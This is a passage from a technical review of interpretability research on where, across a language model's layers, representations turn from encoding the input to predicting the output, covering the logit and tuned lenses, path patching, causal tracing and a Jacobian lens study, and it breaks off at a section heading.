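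To test this more widely, Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts for each feature and counted how many tokens from *ℓ* appeared in them. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing features at random made no significant difference. Among features in the later layers, the same filter still raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the output score adds information beyond a feature's depth. However, part of the improvement is to be expected, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

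AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent check. A separate language model judges whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, and the combined score ranges from 0 to 2. Arad and colleagues used a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder features, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
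| Arad and colleagues' own run, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, only features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the third row with the first. Compared with their own run without the filter, the gain is a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They attribute the difference between the first two rows to a different sample of instructions or to an unstable judge. Selecting for output scores therefore seems to help, but by less than the reported two- to threefold, and asking in the prompt worked about twice as well. The study covers only one family of models and alters one feature at a time.

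Single features may also be the wrong unit for some concepts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it. Sparse autoencoders often split one concept across several features, so adding the related features may improve the selection. If so, how an autoencoder divides the model's activity could affect whether a feature appears input-oriented or output-oriented.

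## Measurements layer by layer

Arad and colleagues scored features one at a time. Most other researchers have followed the whole vector at a token position through the layers and measured how its relation to the input and the output changes. They usually find a change somewhere between the middle of the network and its last layers, but the depth varies with the model, the token and the measure.

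### Early evidence

In a common picture of language models, early layers assemble tokens into words and late layers turn ideas back into tokens. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) described a version of this picture based on individual feed-forward neurons. They replaced the usual activation function with one in which strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. For example, activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. In blinded tests, people could quickly suggest a clear meaning for 60% of neurons with the new function, up from 35%. Early neurons often processed words split over several tokens, or tokens in different languages. Neurons in the middle layers were more abstract, and some late ones helped convert concepts back into tokens.

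This resembles Clancy's account, in which the input side isolates patterns and the output side adds practical detail. But it is based on the neurons that people could interpret, in models built to have more such neurons. Elhage and his co-authors also found evidence that the new function hides other features, so their survey doesn't show how much of each layer fits this description.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, had already tried to measure the change. They trained six-layer transformers of the same design for three tasks. The first model predicted the next token from the tokens before it. The second, a masked model, used the context on both sides to predict tokens that the experimenters had hidden or replaced. The third translated sentences.

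At each layer, they collected the vectors for five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped nearby vectors into 10,000 clusters. They computed the mutual information between a vector's cluster and the token at its position. In the next-token model, this information fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. In the translation model it fell much less, presumably because the part of the model that generates the translation still needs information about the original words.

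In the masked model, information about the input token fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. The input token was also the correct answer in this test, so the vector moved away from a token and then back to it. The crossing theorem allows, but does not require, such a change and return when the two ends of a path match. When Voita and her colleagues instead gave the masked model random replacement tokens, information about the replacement fell with depth and information about the original rose.

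They confirmed the pattern for token identity without estimating information. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 of its occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of similar words and checked how many of each vector's nearest neighbours were the same word. The curves looked much like the earlier ones. In the next-token model, vectors also clustered less by the previous word and more by the next one in later layers.

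### How estimated information can rise

The exact information that a whole layer carries about the input cannot increase from one layer to the next. Voita and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain the recovery in the masked model by noting that they measured one position at a time. Attention can bring in information from other positions, so the information at a single position can actually increase.

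Their estimates can also rise because clustering detects only the largest differences between vectors. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, one for the token and one for the context, and each coordinate is independently positive or negative with equal probability. Three layers only rescale the coordinates, and we sort the vectors into two clusters at each layer.

| Layer | Token coordinate | Context coordinate | What separates the clusters | Estimated information about the token |
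|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3 | ±1 | Token | 1 bit |
| 2 | ±1 | ±3 | Context | 0 bits |
| 3 | ±3 | ±1 | Token | 1 bit |

At every layer, the exact information is 1 bit and a linear decoder could recover the token. The estimate falls and rises because it depends on which coordinate dominates the distances.

The fall in the next-token model probably has a similar explanation. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that, at every layer of such a model, the vector at a position almost always identifies every token up to that position, including the current one. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because Voita and her co-authors used a standard transformer with ReLU neurons. Even so, the model seems more likely to rearrange the vectors, so that the current token no longer determines which ones lie close together, than to lose the information that identifies the token. Locating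 this change is still useful, but it shows only what dominates the vector, and a small component can also affect the output.

### Decoding with the output matrix

A simpler method uses the model's own output matrix, *W*ᵤ. The model computes its scores from the vector at layer *l* plus everything later layers add:

scores = *W*ᵤ norm(*x*ₗ + *F*ₗ(*x*ₗ) + … )

Here norm stands for the rescaling step before the output. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out everything the later layers would add:

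logit lens = *W*ᵤ norm(*x*ₗ)

It gives a score for every token, as if the model had stopped at layer *l*. (Logit is the usual name for such a score.)

Lys and colleagues applied this idea to models that share one set of token vectors between the embedding and output matrices. In these models, one can use the same set to compare a vector with both the current token and the next token. They ran Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 random sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and counted how often the current token and the next token were each among the five best matches at each layer. The current token dominated until the next token overtook it around layer 17 of 26. With continuous similarity scores, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed similar transitions at other depths.

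In their example from the article about the Fourier transform, the transition happens at different layers for different tokens. The vector at "musical" still decodes to "musical" in layer 20 and then switches directly to "instrument". The vector at "chord" decodes to "chord" until layer 9, to "chords" in layer 10, to "itself" from layer 11 to layer 17, and then to "into", the actual next token. The vector at "into" stops decoding to "into" after layer 6 but doesn't consistently decode to a plausible next word until layer 21. Layer 17 therefore summarizes many separate transitions and isn't a point where the tokens all change together.

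The matching rule also conflates a vector's orientation with the accuracy of the model's prediction. The word after "musical" in the article is "chord", so a vector that decodes to "instrument" matches neither the current token nor the actual next one. The example shows the next token for six positions. In the last six layers, only two of these positions settle on that token, and a third position decodes to it in some layers. Allowing five matches instead of one reduces this problem, but comparing each vector with the model's own final prediction would avoid it.

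The continuous score has a different weakness. If *h* is the vector, *e*₁ the current token's embedding and *e*₂ the next token's, placing *h* on the line between the two embeddings gives

score = (*h* − *e*₁) · (*e*₂ − *e*₁) / |*e*₂ − *e*₁|²

On this scale from 0 to 1, a vector exactly halfway between the two embeddings scores 0.5. A vector unrelated to either token can also score 0.5. If the embeddings are equally long and at right angles, and *h* is at right angles to both, the numerator is |*e*₁|² and the denominator is 2|*e*₁|². A smooth rise in the score could therefore hide middle layers where *h* matches neither token, as in the decoded example. Lys and colleagues also report *h*'s similarity to each embedding separately, which is better suited to detecting such layers.

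### Does next-token prediction require a transition?

Lys and his co-authors argue that a next-token predictor *must* shift from the current token to the next one. This assumes the two tokens differ. In "ha ha ha" or a row of zeros, the vector can start and finish at the same token without a transition, as in the masked model.

When the current and next tokens differ, the argument is strongest for models that use the same token vectors for input and output. The initial vector is the current token's embedding, and the final vector must score highest for the next token if the model predicts well. The crossing theorem therefore guarantees, without any experiment, that the best match changes between input and output. The experiment shows how deep in the network the change occurs and that many middle layers match neither token.

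Models with separate embedding and output matrices do not face the same constraint. For instance, the embedding of "Barack" could already be a vector that the output matrix turns into a high score for "Obama", so it would represent the current token and predict the next one from the start. Lys and colleagues note that models with more than 70 billion parameters rarely share one matrix for both roles, so their claim that useful paths must cross is weakest for the largest models.

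The argument also assumes that similarity to token embeddings measures orientation. A vector might encode that the text is a legal contract, or that a verb has to come soon, without being close to any single token. It might also contain an early prediction of the next word in a form that the output matrix can't yet decode. Either could explain an odd match such as "AddTagHelper", and we can't determine which is right from the match alone.

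### Weakening the skip connections

To test their idea that the remains of the current token interfere with prediction, Lys and colleagues trained models with 12 layers and 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They weakened the skip connection around one layer at a time. Removing it completely made training worse. In another version, the model learned where to weaken it.

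| Benchmark | Ordinary model's accuracy | Gain with a fixed layer | Gain with a learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 28.46 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| LAMBADA | 32.99 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| OpenWebText | 34.74 | +0.10 | +0.76 |
| Fineweb-Edu | 38.87 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

The gains are small, and the comparison gives a single result for each version and benchmark.

The location of the gains is a more serious problem for the explanation. Among the fixed choices, weakening the connection around the first layer helped most, and the last layer came second. The learned version also concentrated on the last layer. If interference began when the vector turned towards the next token, we would expect weakening the connection just after that point to help most, around two thirds of the way through if these small models resemble Gemma. Weakening the first connection does reduce the current token's share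 of the residual stream, so the result is compatible with interference from that token, but it doesn't support the idea that interference starts at the transition. The paper concludes that fixed cuts can help when they come late, which fits the last layer but not the better result for the first.

### The biases of the lenses

The logit lens relies on vectors at every depth using the code that the output matrix decodes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that they often don't. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was systematically biased toward some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a model with 160 million parameters and a related one with 12 billion differed by only 0.0068 bits.

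In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token under the logit lens was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Belrose and colleagues count this as a failure because they want to know what the model is about to predict. Lys and colleagues take it as evidence that a vector is still input-oriented. Both readings are reasonable, but a vector that decodes to its input token may also contain a prediction that the logit lens misses.

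Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which first translates the vector into the code of the final layer:

tuned lens = *W*ᵤ norm(*A*ₗ*x*ₗ + *b*ₗ)

For each layer, the tuned lens uses a matrix *A*ₗ and a constant vector *b*ₗ to translate the layer's activations before decoding them. Both are trained to make the decoded probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. The tuned lens is much less biased than the logit lens, which decodes activations without translating them, and it predicts the next token better. A translation trained for one layer also works on nearby layers with only a modest loss. This suggests that the representation usually changes gradually across layers, although in a 12-billion-parameter model two unusually large dimensions appeared abruptly at layer 4.

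*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tuned lens reveals facts much earlier in the network than the logit lens does. This does not necessarily place the transition earlier, because the tuned lens is trained only to predict the output. Applied to the initial embedding, and leaving out the rescaling, it computes *W*ᵤ(*A*₀*W*ₑ*t* + *b*₀). Like the direct path, this might predict "Obama" from a vector that encodes only that the current token is "Barack". An early prediction therefore shows only that this decoder can predict the output from the vector, which may still be input-oriented.

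The choice between the lenses doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can help explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no significant difference. The check was exploratory and used one random seed and only some of the layers.

### Three phases in multilingual models

If a model's input and output are in different languages, we can separately measure when it has the right meaning and when it has the right word. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate. Other prompts asked the models to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a sentence. The correct answer was always a single Chinese token with a single-token English equivalent, so they could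 use the logit lens to measure the probability of each.

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. When a model translated "fleur" into Chinese, for example, middle layers decoded to "flower" and the last ones to the Chinese word.

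Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the vectors pointed in the directions that the output matrix uses for tokens. They called this token energy and scaled it so that a typical token's own vector has a value of 100%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the measurements together suggested three phases.

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | Most probable language |
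|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, out of a maximum of 15 | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

They interpret these as working on the input, working in a space of concepts, and converting concepts into words of the target language. They think the concepts are closer to English words than to Chinese ones because nearly 90% of the training text was English. They don't conclude that the model first translates everything into English.

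A measure like that of Lys and colleagues would put "flower" in the "neither" group because it is neither the input word nor the output word, even though it captures the meaning of both. The meaning of the output is in effect settled by the second phase, but the state doesn't favour the right language until the third. The transition therefore comes at layer 41 if we take meaning to represent the output, or at layer 71 if we also require the right language.

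Wendler and his co-authors avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the final Chinese answer could have erased the English stage they were looking for. But the logit lens can't detect anything in directions that the output matrix doesn't use, so the first phase could contain a good deal about the answer that the lens misses. The prompts were also short and artificial. In the repetition task, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's, so the detour is clearer in some tasks than in others.

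Early tests on Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. *Getting More from Less* (2024) describes a related hypothesis, that models solve tasks through English with help from multilingual knowledge and then answer in the target language. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), Chengzhi Zhong and colleagues applied the logit lens to models trained on much more Japanese and found both Japanese and English in the middle layers. The middle phase may therefore be more general than its bias toward English.

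### The shape of the representations

Geometry offers a way to look for a change without decoding any tokens. A vector in a language model may have 4,096 coordinates, but the vectors that actually occur vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of these ways is the intrinsic dimension. One can estimate it by counting neighbours. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of points within reach, and in *d* dimensions it multiplies the number by 2ᵈ. If *r*ₖ is the distance to the *k*th nearest neighbour, then approximately

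*r*₂ₖ / *r*ₖ = 2^(1/*d*)

A ratio of 1.41 indicates about two dimensions, and a ratio of 1.07 about ten.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied a more careful version of this estimate to five 32-layer models. They took the last-token vector from 50,000 short passages in each of three collections. In four of the models, the dimension started rising around layer 6 or 7, reached a peak, and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak was absent in untrained models and much smaller when the tokens were shuffled, so it seems to depend on learned processing of language.

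Passages whose vectors were closest to each other at the peak were far apart at the input. Cheng and her colleagues also trained small decoders to recover properties of the text. During the peak, the decoders for a sentence's length and the words it contained became less accurate, while those for grammatical and semantic properties reached or approached their best accuracy. Afterwards, the grammatical and semantic decoders stayed about as accurate, and it became easier again to detect particular words. Cheng and her colleagues suggest that the model needs concrete words again as it prepares its output.

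The peak therefore seems to mark a change from representing the input's surface form to representing its grammar and meaning. Both concern the input, so this is not the transition to output-oriented representations. The peak also had no clear relation to how well a layer's arrangement of passages predicted the last layer's arrangement. It may still explain why the middle layers match neither the current token nor the next, because a representation can move away from the input's surface form well before it becomes output-oriented.

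Next-token prediction error tended to be lower when the peak started earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between starting depth and error). Cheng and colleagues suggest that analyzing the input early leaves more layers for refining the prediction. But the correlation comes from only fifteen combinations of model and collection, so it can't show that the peak's position causes the difference.

### Removing and swapping layers

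Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Interfering with the first layer severely damaged performance, as did swapping the last two layers of the Pythia models, but the middle layers tolerated both changes. Swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. If the middle contained a sharp boundary between two kinds of work, we might expect the network to fail when the layers around it were reordered. The results therefore count against such a boundary, at least one that depends on the exact order of two layers.

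Lad and colleagues nevertheless propose four stages, partly on the basis of these results and partly from other measurements:

1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
2. The model then builds features from the context. Other studies find that many properties of the text become easier to decode in these layers, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
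3. From about the halfway point, the model converts these features into predictions of the next token.
4. In the last layers, it adjusts the probabilities and removes features that it no longer needs.

The evidence for the last two stages comes largely from counting neurons by their effect on token scores. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by *W*ᵤ shows how the neuron would change the score of each token. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the models and were most common at about 85% of the depth. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. As prediction neurons became more common, the logit lens's predictions approached the final output faster.

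This is some of the better evidence that different layers do different work, since it concerns what the layers contribute and not only what the vectors resemble. However, the counts include only effects that are visible through *W*ᵤ, so an early neuron that affects the next token through several later ones might not appear in either group. Lad and his co-authors also stress that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can happen at once, and that averaging over a million tokens may hide differences between kinds of token.

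### How later layers use earlier results

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, added a test of how each layer affects other token positions. An attention head can use information from an earlier position only if the residual stream there contains it. If a layer mainly prepares the prediction at the current position, skipping the layer at that position should have little effect on later tokens.

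In one test on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school mathematics problems, researchers skipped one layer at all positions up to a chosen point and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly affected later positions. Skipping one in the second half had very little effect on them, except for a few layers near the top, but the second-half layers were still important for the prediction at their own position. This seems closer to measuring a functional transition than checking whether a vector resembles a word, because it shows where a layer's results stop being useful for anything except the next output.

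Three other measures changed near the same depth. The size of each layer's contribution, relative to the vector it was added to, dropped around the middle. The contributions tended to point against that vector for much of the first half and along it after the middle. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the model's final probabilities. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token probabilities.

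The change in direction is the hardest of these to interpret. Csordás and colleagues read it as a move from erasing features to strengthening them. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) seems to find the reverse in the weights of 12 models. It compares the direction that activates each neuron with the direction the neuron writes. The two directions tend to be similar in early layers and opposite in late ones, which suggests that early neurons enrich the residual stream and late ones deplete it. Both results can be correct, because Csordás and colleagues measured the total contribution of whole layers, including attention, on real text, while the other study compared the weights of individual neurons. But then "strengthening" and "erasing" don't mark the transition well unless we specify what is strengthened or erased.

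Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models used later layers for harder problems. When they fitted linear maps from a small Qwen model to a larger one, layers at the same relative depth corresponded best. A larger model therefore seems to spread similar work over more layers, which gives some reason to compare transitions by relative depth rather than layer number.

### Image classifiers

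In image classifiers, a linear decoder can often recover the answer well before the last layer. Wojciech Masarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found that deep classifiers divide into two parts during training. The first, the extractor, makes the classes linearly separable. The second, the tunnel, compresses the representations but adds little to the accuracy. The tunnel's length depends on how large the network is for its task. The tunnel also makes the representations less useful for images unlike those in the training set.

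If we measure usable information with a linear decoder, the class is fully available at the start of the tunnel. We could place the transition there and treat the rest as output-oriented, but this raises the same problem as Clancy's photograph classifier, whose output is itself a description of the input. The tunnel may only discard details of the picture that don't affect its class.

Richard Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, treat each layer as a point in a space of possible representations. Two layers are close in this space if they arrange the same set of images in similar ways. The correct labels are another point, so one can measure how far the step from one layer to the next goes towards them. This defines progress towards the labels precisely without requiring a sharp boundary between input-oriented and output-oriented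 representations. However, the measure applies to whole layers, and a layer can sort images the way the labels do without having a different kind of content from the layer before.

### Comparing the depths

The results from language models look more alike when we convert them to relative depth, but they don't point to one layer.

| Measure | Model | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of the high-dimensional phase (Cheng and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B | About 20% to 60% |
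| Drop in effects on later tokens (Csordás and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | About 50% |
| Right meaning becomes decodable (Wendler and colleagues) | Llama-2-70B | About 50% |
| Next token overtakes the current one (Lys and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B | About 65% |
| Prediction neurons are most common (Lad and colleagues) | Several | About 85% |
| Right language becomes most probable (Wendler and colleagues) | Llama-2-70B | Almost 90% |

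Some of the measurements differ because they detect different stages of a change. Effects on later tokens drop as the change begins, two curves cross midway through it, and the right language appears near its end. A gradual change that starts halfway through the network and finishes near the output would fit most of the table. It would also fit Clancy's expectation that the divide is closer to the output when the input is rich and the output is meagre, though he gives no figure to test against the measurements.

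Comparisons within one model avoid some of the uncertainty. In Gemma-2-2B, Arad and colleagues found features with high output scores mostly in the last third of the layers, which begins almost exactly where Lys and colleagues saw the next token overtake the current one. Both groups compared the model's activity with tokens through the output matrix, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Csordás and colleagues provide a better check in Llama 3.1 70B. They used two measures that don't depend on the output matrix, the effects on later tokens and the sizes of the contributions, and both changed near the same depth as the logit lens results.

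In Pythia-6.9B, the measures mark separate events. The high-dimensional phase begins around layer 7. If the model follows the general pattern that Lad and colleagues report, prediction neurons should appear around layer 16 and peak near layer 27. For roughly the first half of the network, the model's vectors can therefore become less tied to the literal wording of the text while the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.

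## Tests that intervene on paths

Layer-by-layer measurements mostly score the whole vector at a token position, so they can't settle a claim about every path. Suppose ten paths contribute equally to a vector, and at one layer nine of them switch from tracking the current word to promoting the next word. The score rises by 0.9, but the tenth path may also be useful, and it might switch much earlier or spend many layers doing neither.

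A decoder can find information that the network doesn't use, such as bit *c* in the four-bit network. A language model could likewise carry a record of the current token up to its last layer without using it. To find out which information on a path affects the output, one has to change that information and see whether the output changes.

### Patching one path at a time

Patching means replacing an internal activity with its value from another run, to see what changes downstream. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show how to restrict the replacement to a single path. Their example is a network of two layers with a skip connection around each:

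*A* = *x* + *f*₀(*x*)

output = *A* + *f*₁(*A*)

For example, suppose the first layer doubles what it receives and the second layer squares it. An input of 1 gives *A* = 3 and an output of 3 + 9 = 12. An input of 2 gives *A* = 6 and an output of 6 + 36 = 42.

In ordinary patching, we run the network on the input 2 and record the first layer's result, which is 4. We then run the network on the input 1, but replace the first layer's usual result of 2 with this 4. *A* becomes 5 and the output rises from 12 to 30. The first layer clearly matters, but the patch altered both paths from it to the output, the direct one and the one through the second layer.

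Path patching separates them by giving each path its own copy of the input:

output = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₄) + *x*₃) + *f*₀(*x*₂) + *x*₁

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. We now set one copy to 2 and leave the others at 1.

| Path | Copy set to 2 | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around both layers | *x*₁ | 13 | +1 |
| Through the first layer only | *x*₂ | 14 | +2 |
| Through the second layer only | *x*₃ | 19 | +7 |
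| Through both layers | *x*₄ | 28 | +16 |

The ordinary patch had mixed the +2 and the +16. The four changes add up to 26, but changing the whole input raises the output by 30. The remaining 4 appears only when both inputs to the second layer change together, so it can't be attributed to any single path.

In a language model, the two inputs are two texts. Researchers usually name the paths they consider important, feed the second text to all the others, and measure how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues summarise the result as

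proportion explained = 1 − (change when only the other paths get the second text) / (change when all paths get it)

They applied this to a two-layer transformer without feed-forward parts that had learned to continue repeated phrases. After a text that mentions Nathan, for instance, the model predicts "athan" after a later "N". In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, and a head in the second layer uses these marks to find what followed the earlier "N" and copies it. They patched only paths through the second-layer heads that do the copying. The paths in the standard account explained 28.2% of those heads' effect. Adding paths on which first-layer heads pass on the token at their own position raised this to 48.6%, and including a longer stretch of preceding context raised it to 55.2%. Adding paths for a general tendency to repeat earlier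 words raised it to 73.5%.

Studies also differ in what they count as one path. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), where they measured how one attention head influences another. They froze the other heads at their original values but let the feed-forward parts recompute, so their "path" between two heads includes every route through the feed-forward parts. If one of those routes lacked a transition, a test of all the routes together could miss that.

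Path patching also doesn't show what the values on a path represent. The table shows that the path through both layers matters most, but not whether its intermediate value is input-oriented or output-oriented.

### How backup paths hide each other

Suppose three paths each copy the same input bit, and the output is the majority of the three copies. If we give one path the opposite bit, the output stays the same because the other two copies still form a majority. So no path counts as useful when we test it alone, although the network needs at least two of them and altering two at once reverses the output.

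Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a vote like this to warn that their method measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. Any two of the three paths explain the behaviour perfectly, so a researcher who wants the smallest sufficient set will leave out the third and never examine it, even if it is the one without a transition.

A backup may do nothing until the main path fails. Tom McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model and found that later layers often partly compensated for the removal, which they called the Hydra effect.

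One remedy is to test each path after altering some of the others. A path then counts as useful if, for some small set of other paths, altering the path along with the set does more damage than altering the set alone. This resembles the condition Venkatesh and colleagues use to decide whether a connection carries information, and it has the same drawback: there are many combinations to test, since a thousand paths form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

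### How a fact reaches the answer

The best-known attempts to trace one piece of information through a language model date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now very old. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, they leave the input unchanged and store every internal state. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts the answer. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore one stored state and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. Restoring a state worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token and in the late layers at the prompt's last token. Feed-forward parts mattered most at the subject and attention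 at the end of the prompt.

Mor Geva and colleagues (2023) then used attention knockout, which blocks one position from attending to another across a chosen range of layers. They concluded that early feed-forward sublayers add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token. Information from the words that specify the question ("is in downtown") reaches the last position before information about the subject does. Attention heads in the upper layers then pick out the fact that answers the question.

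This account suggests that the path from "Space Needle" to "Seattle" has its transition when a head moves "Seattle" to the last position. The model reads from left to right, so the vector at "Needle" can't depend on the words after it. At that point "Seattle" is only one of several facts about the tower, and the text might turn out to be about its height instead. At the last position, the same content works as an answer. A layer-by-layer plot of the last position alone would show only the arrival of "Seattle".

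Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later showed that noise and patching can give different results, using prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number 88.1% of the time. Feeding noise to either of two heads lowered that share to 82.5% or 83.9%, while substituting a different number left it at 88.0% or 88.3%. The two heads probably help the model recognise that there is a number, not which one. Causal tracing can likewise pick out states that only help the model recognise the subject as a name. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layers it identifies are little help in choosing where to edit a model to change a fact. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2024) found several separate mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer, so the route through the enriched subject is probably one of several.

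### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a much larger set of interventions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer *l* they compute

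*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the residual stream at one position after layer *l*, and *h*_final is the residual stream after the last layer at the same position or any later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table that gives the effect of a tiny change in each number of *h*ₗ on each number of *h*_final. If a nudge has three times its size by the end of the network in one text and its original size in another, the average entry is 2. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions in 1,000 texts, to keep what a direction generally disposes the model to say and remove effects peculiar to one context. They then decode the result with the output matrix:

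Jacobian lens = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. If *J*ₗ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found the tuned lens less useful because it tended to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps they wanted to see.

The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the vectors. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of states that can be built from a few such directions. They compare it to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes.

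They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens produces mostly noise. Between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth, which they identify as the workspace, it shows words that persist over neighbouring positions and often appear in neither the text nor the answer. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" in this range. In the last few layers, which they call "motor" layers, it instead showed the next token the model had to copy.

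One experiment supports the lower boundary without using the lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, for sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences. In early layers, the vector moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the proportions. From a depth of 38% onward, it stayed close to one country as the proportions changed, then switched abruptly to the other. But this switch concerns which country the *input* mentions, so it doesn't mark the start of output-oriented representations.

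The upper boundary looks more like the transition, and it is close to the depth at which Wendler and colleagues saw Llama-2 switch to the right language. Gurnee and colleagues placed it by inspecting several statistics, without a principled definition of what separates the workspace from the motor layers. Predictions of the next token sometimes appear well before this boundary. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the change is more gradual in some models, and that sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is.

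### Replacing what the lens shows

To test whether the model uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues measured a vector's coordinates along two words' directions, swapped them, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, the model answered soccer. After they swapped the coordinates for "soccer" and "rugby", it answered rugby. Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

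They then split each concept's full representation into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. Intervening with the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials, while intervening with the remainder succeeded in 5%. When they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, intervening with the remainder had no effect. This last step works much like path patching, because it blocks the routes through the J-space and leaves the others open. For naming a chosen item, the useful paths from this point on seem to run through the J-space.

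The same exchange can redirect several tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 192 trials with sixteen kinds of question, the model gave the correct new answer in 76, and in 101 when the exchange was twice as strong. Failures were more common when the original concept had been only weakly present. Such exchanges could also change answers that depend on an unstated intermediate step.

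The exchange changed the model's output on some tasks but not others. In eight tests, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage in one language and exchanged its representation of that language for that of another. When they exchanged Spanish for French, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence wasn't evidence that a task depended on it. However, they made the exchange only at the question's tokens, so the continuation could have drawn on the unaltered representation of "Spanish" at the passage's tokens.

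A test with line breaks gives better evidence of a bypass. To continue a text whose lines have a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters a line contains. When it only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and an exchange at every position that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties left the line breaks where they were. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the exchange changed its answer from 46 to 65. The character count therefore reaches the decision to break a line by a path outside the J-space, at least as far as the lens can detect. (It detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens.)

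### Removing the workspace

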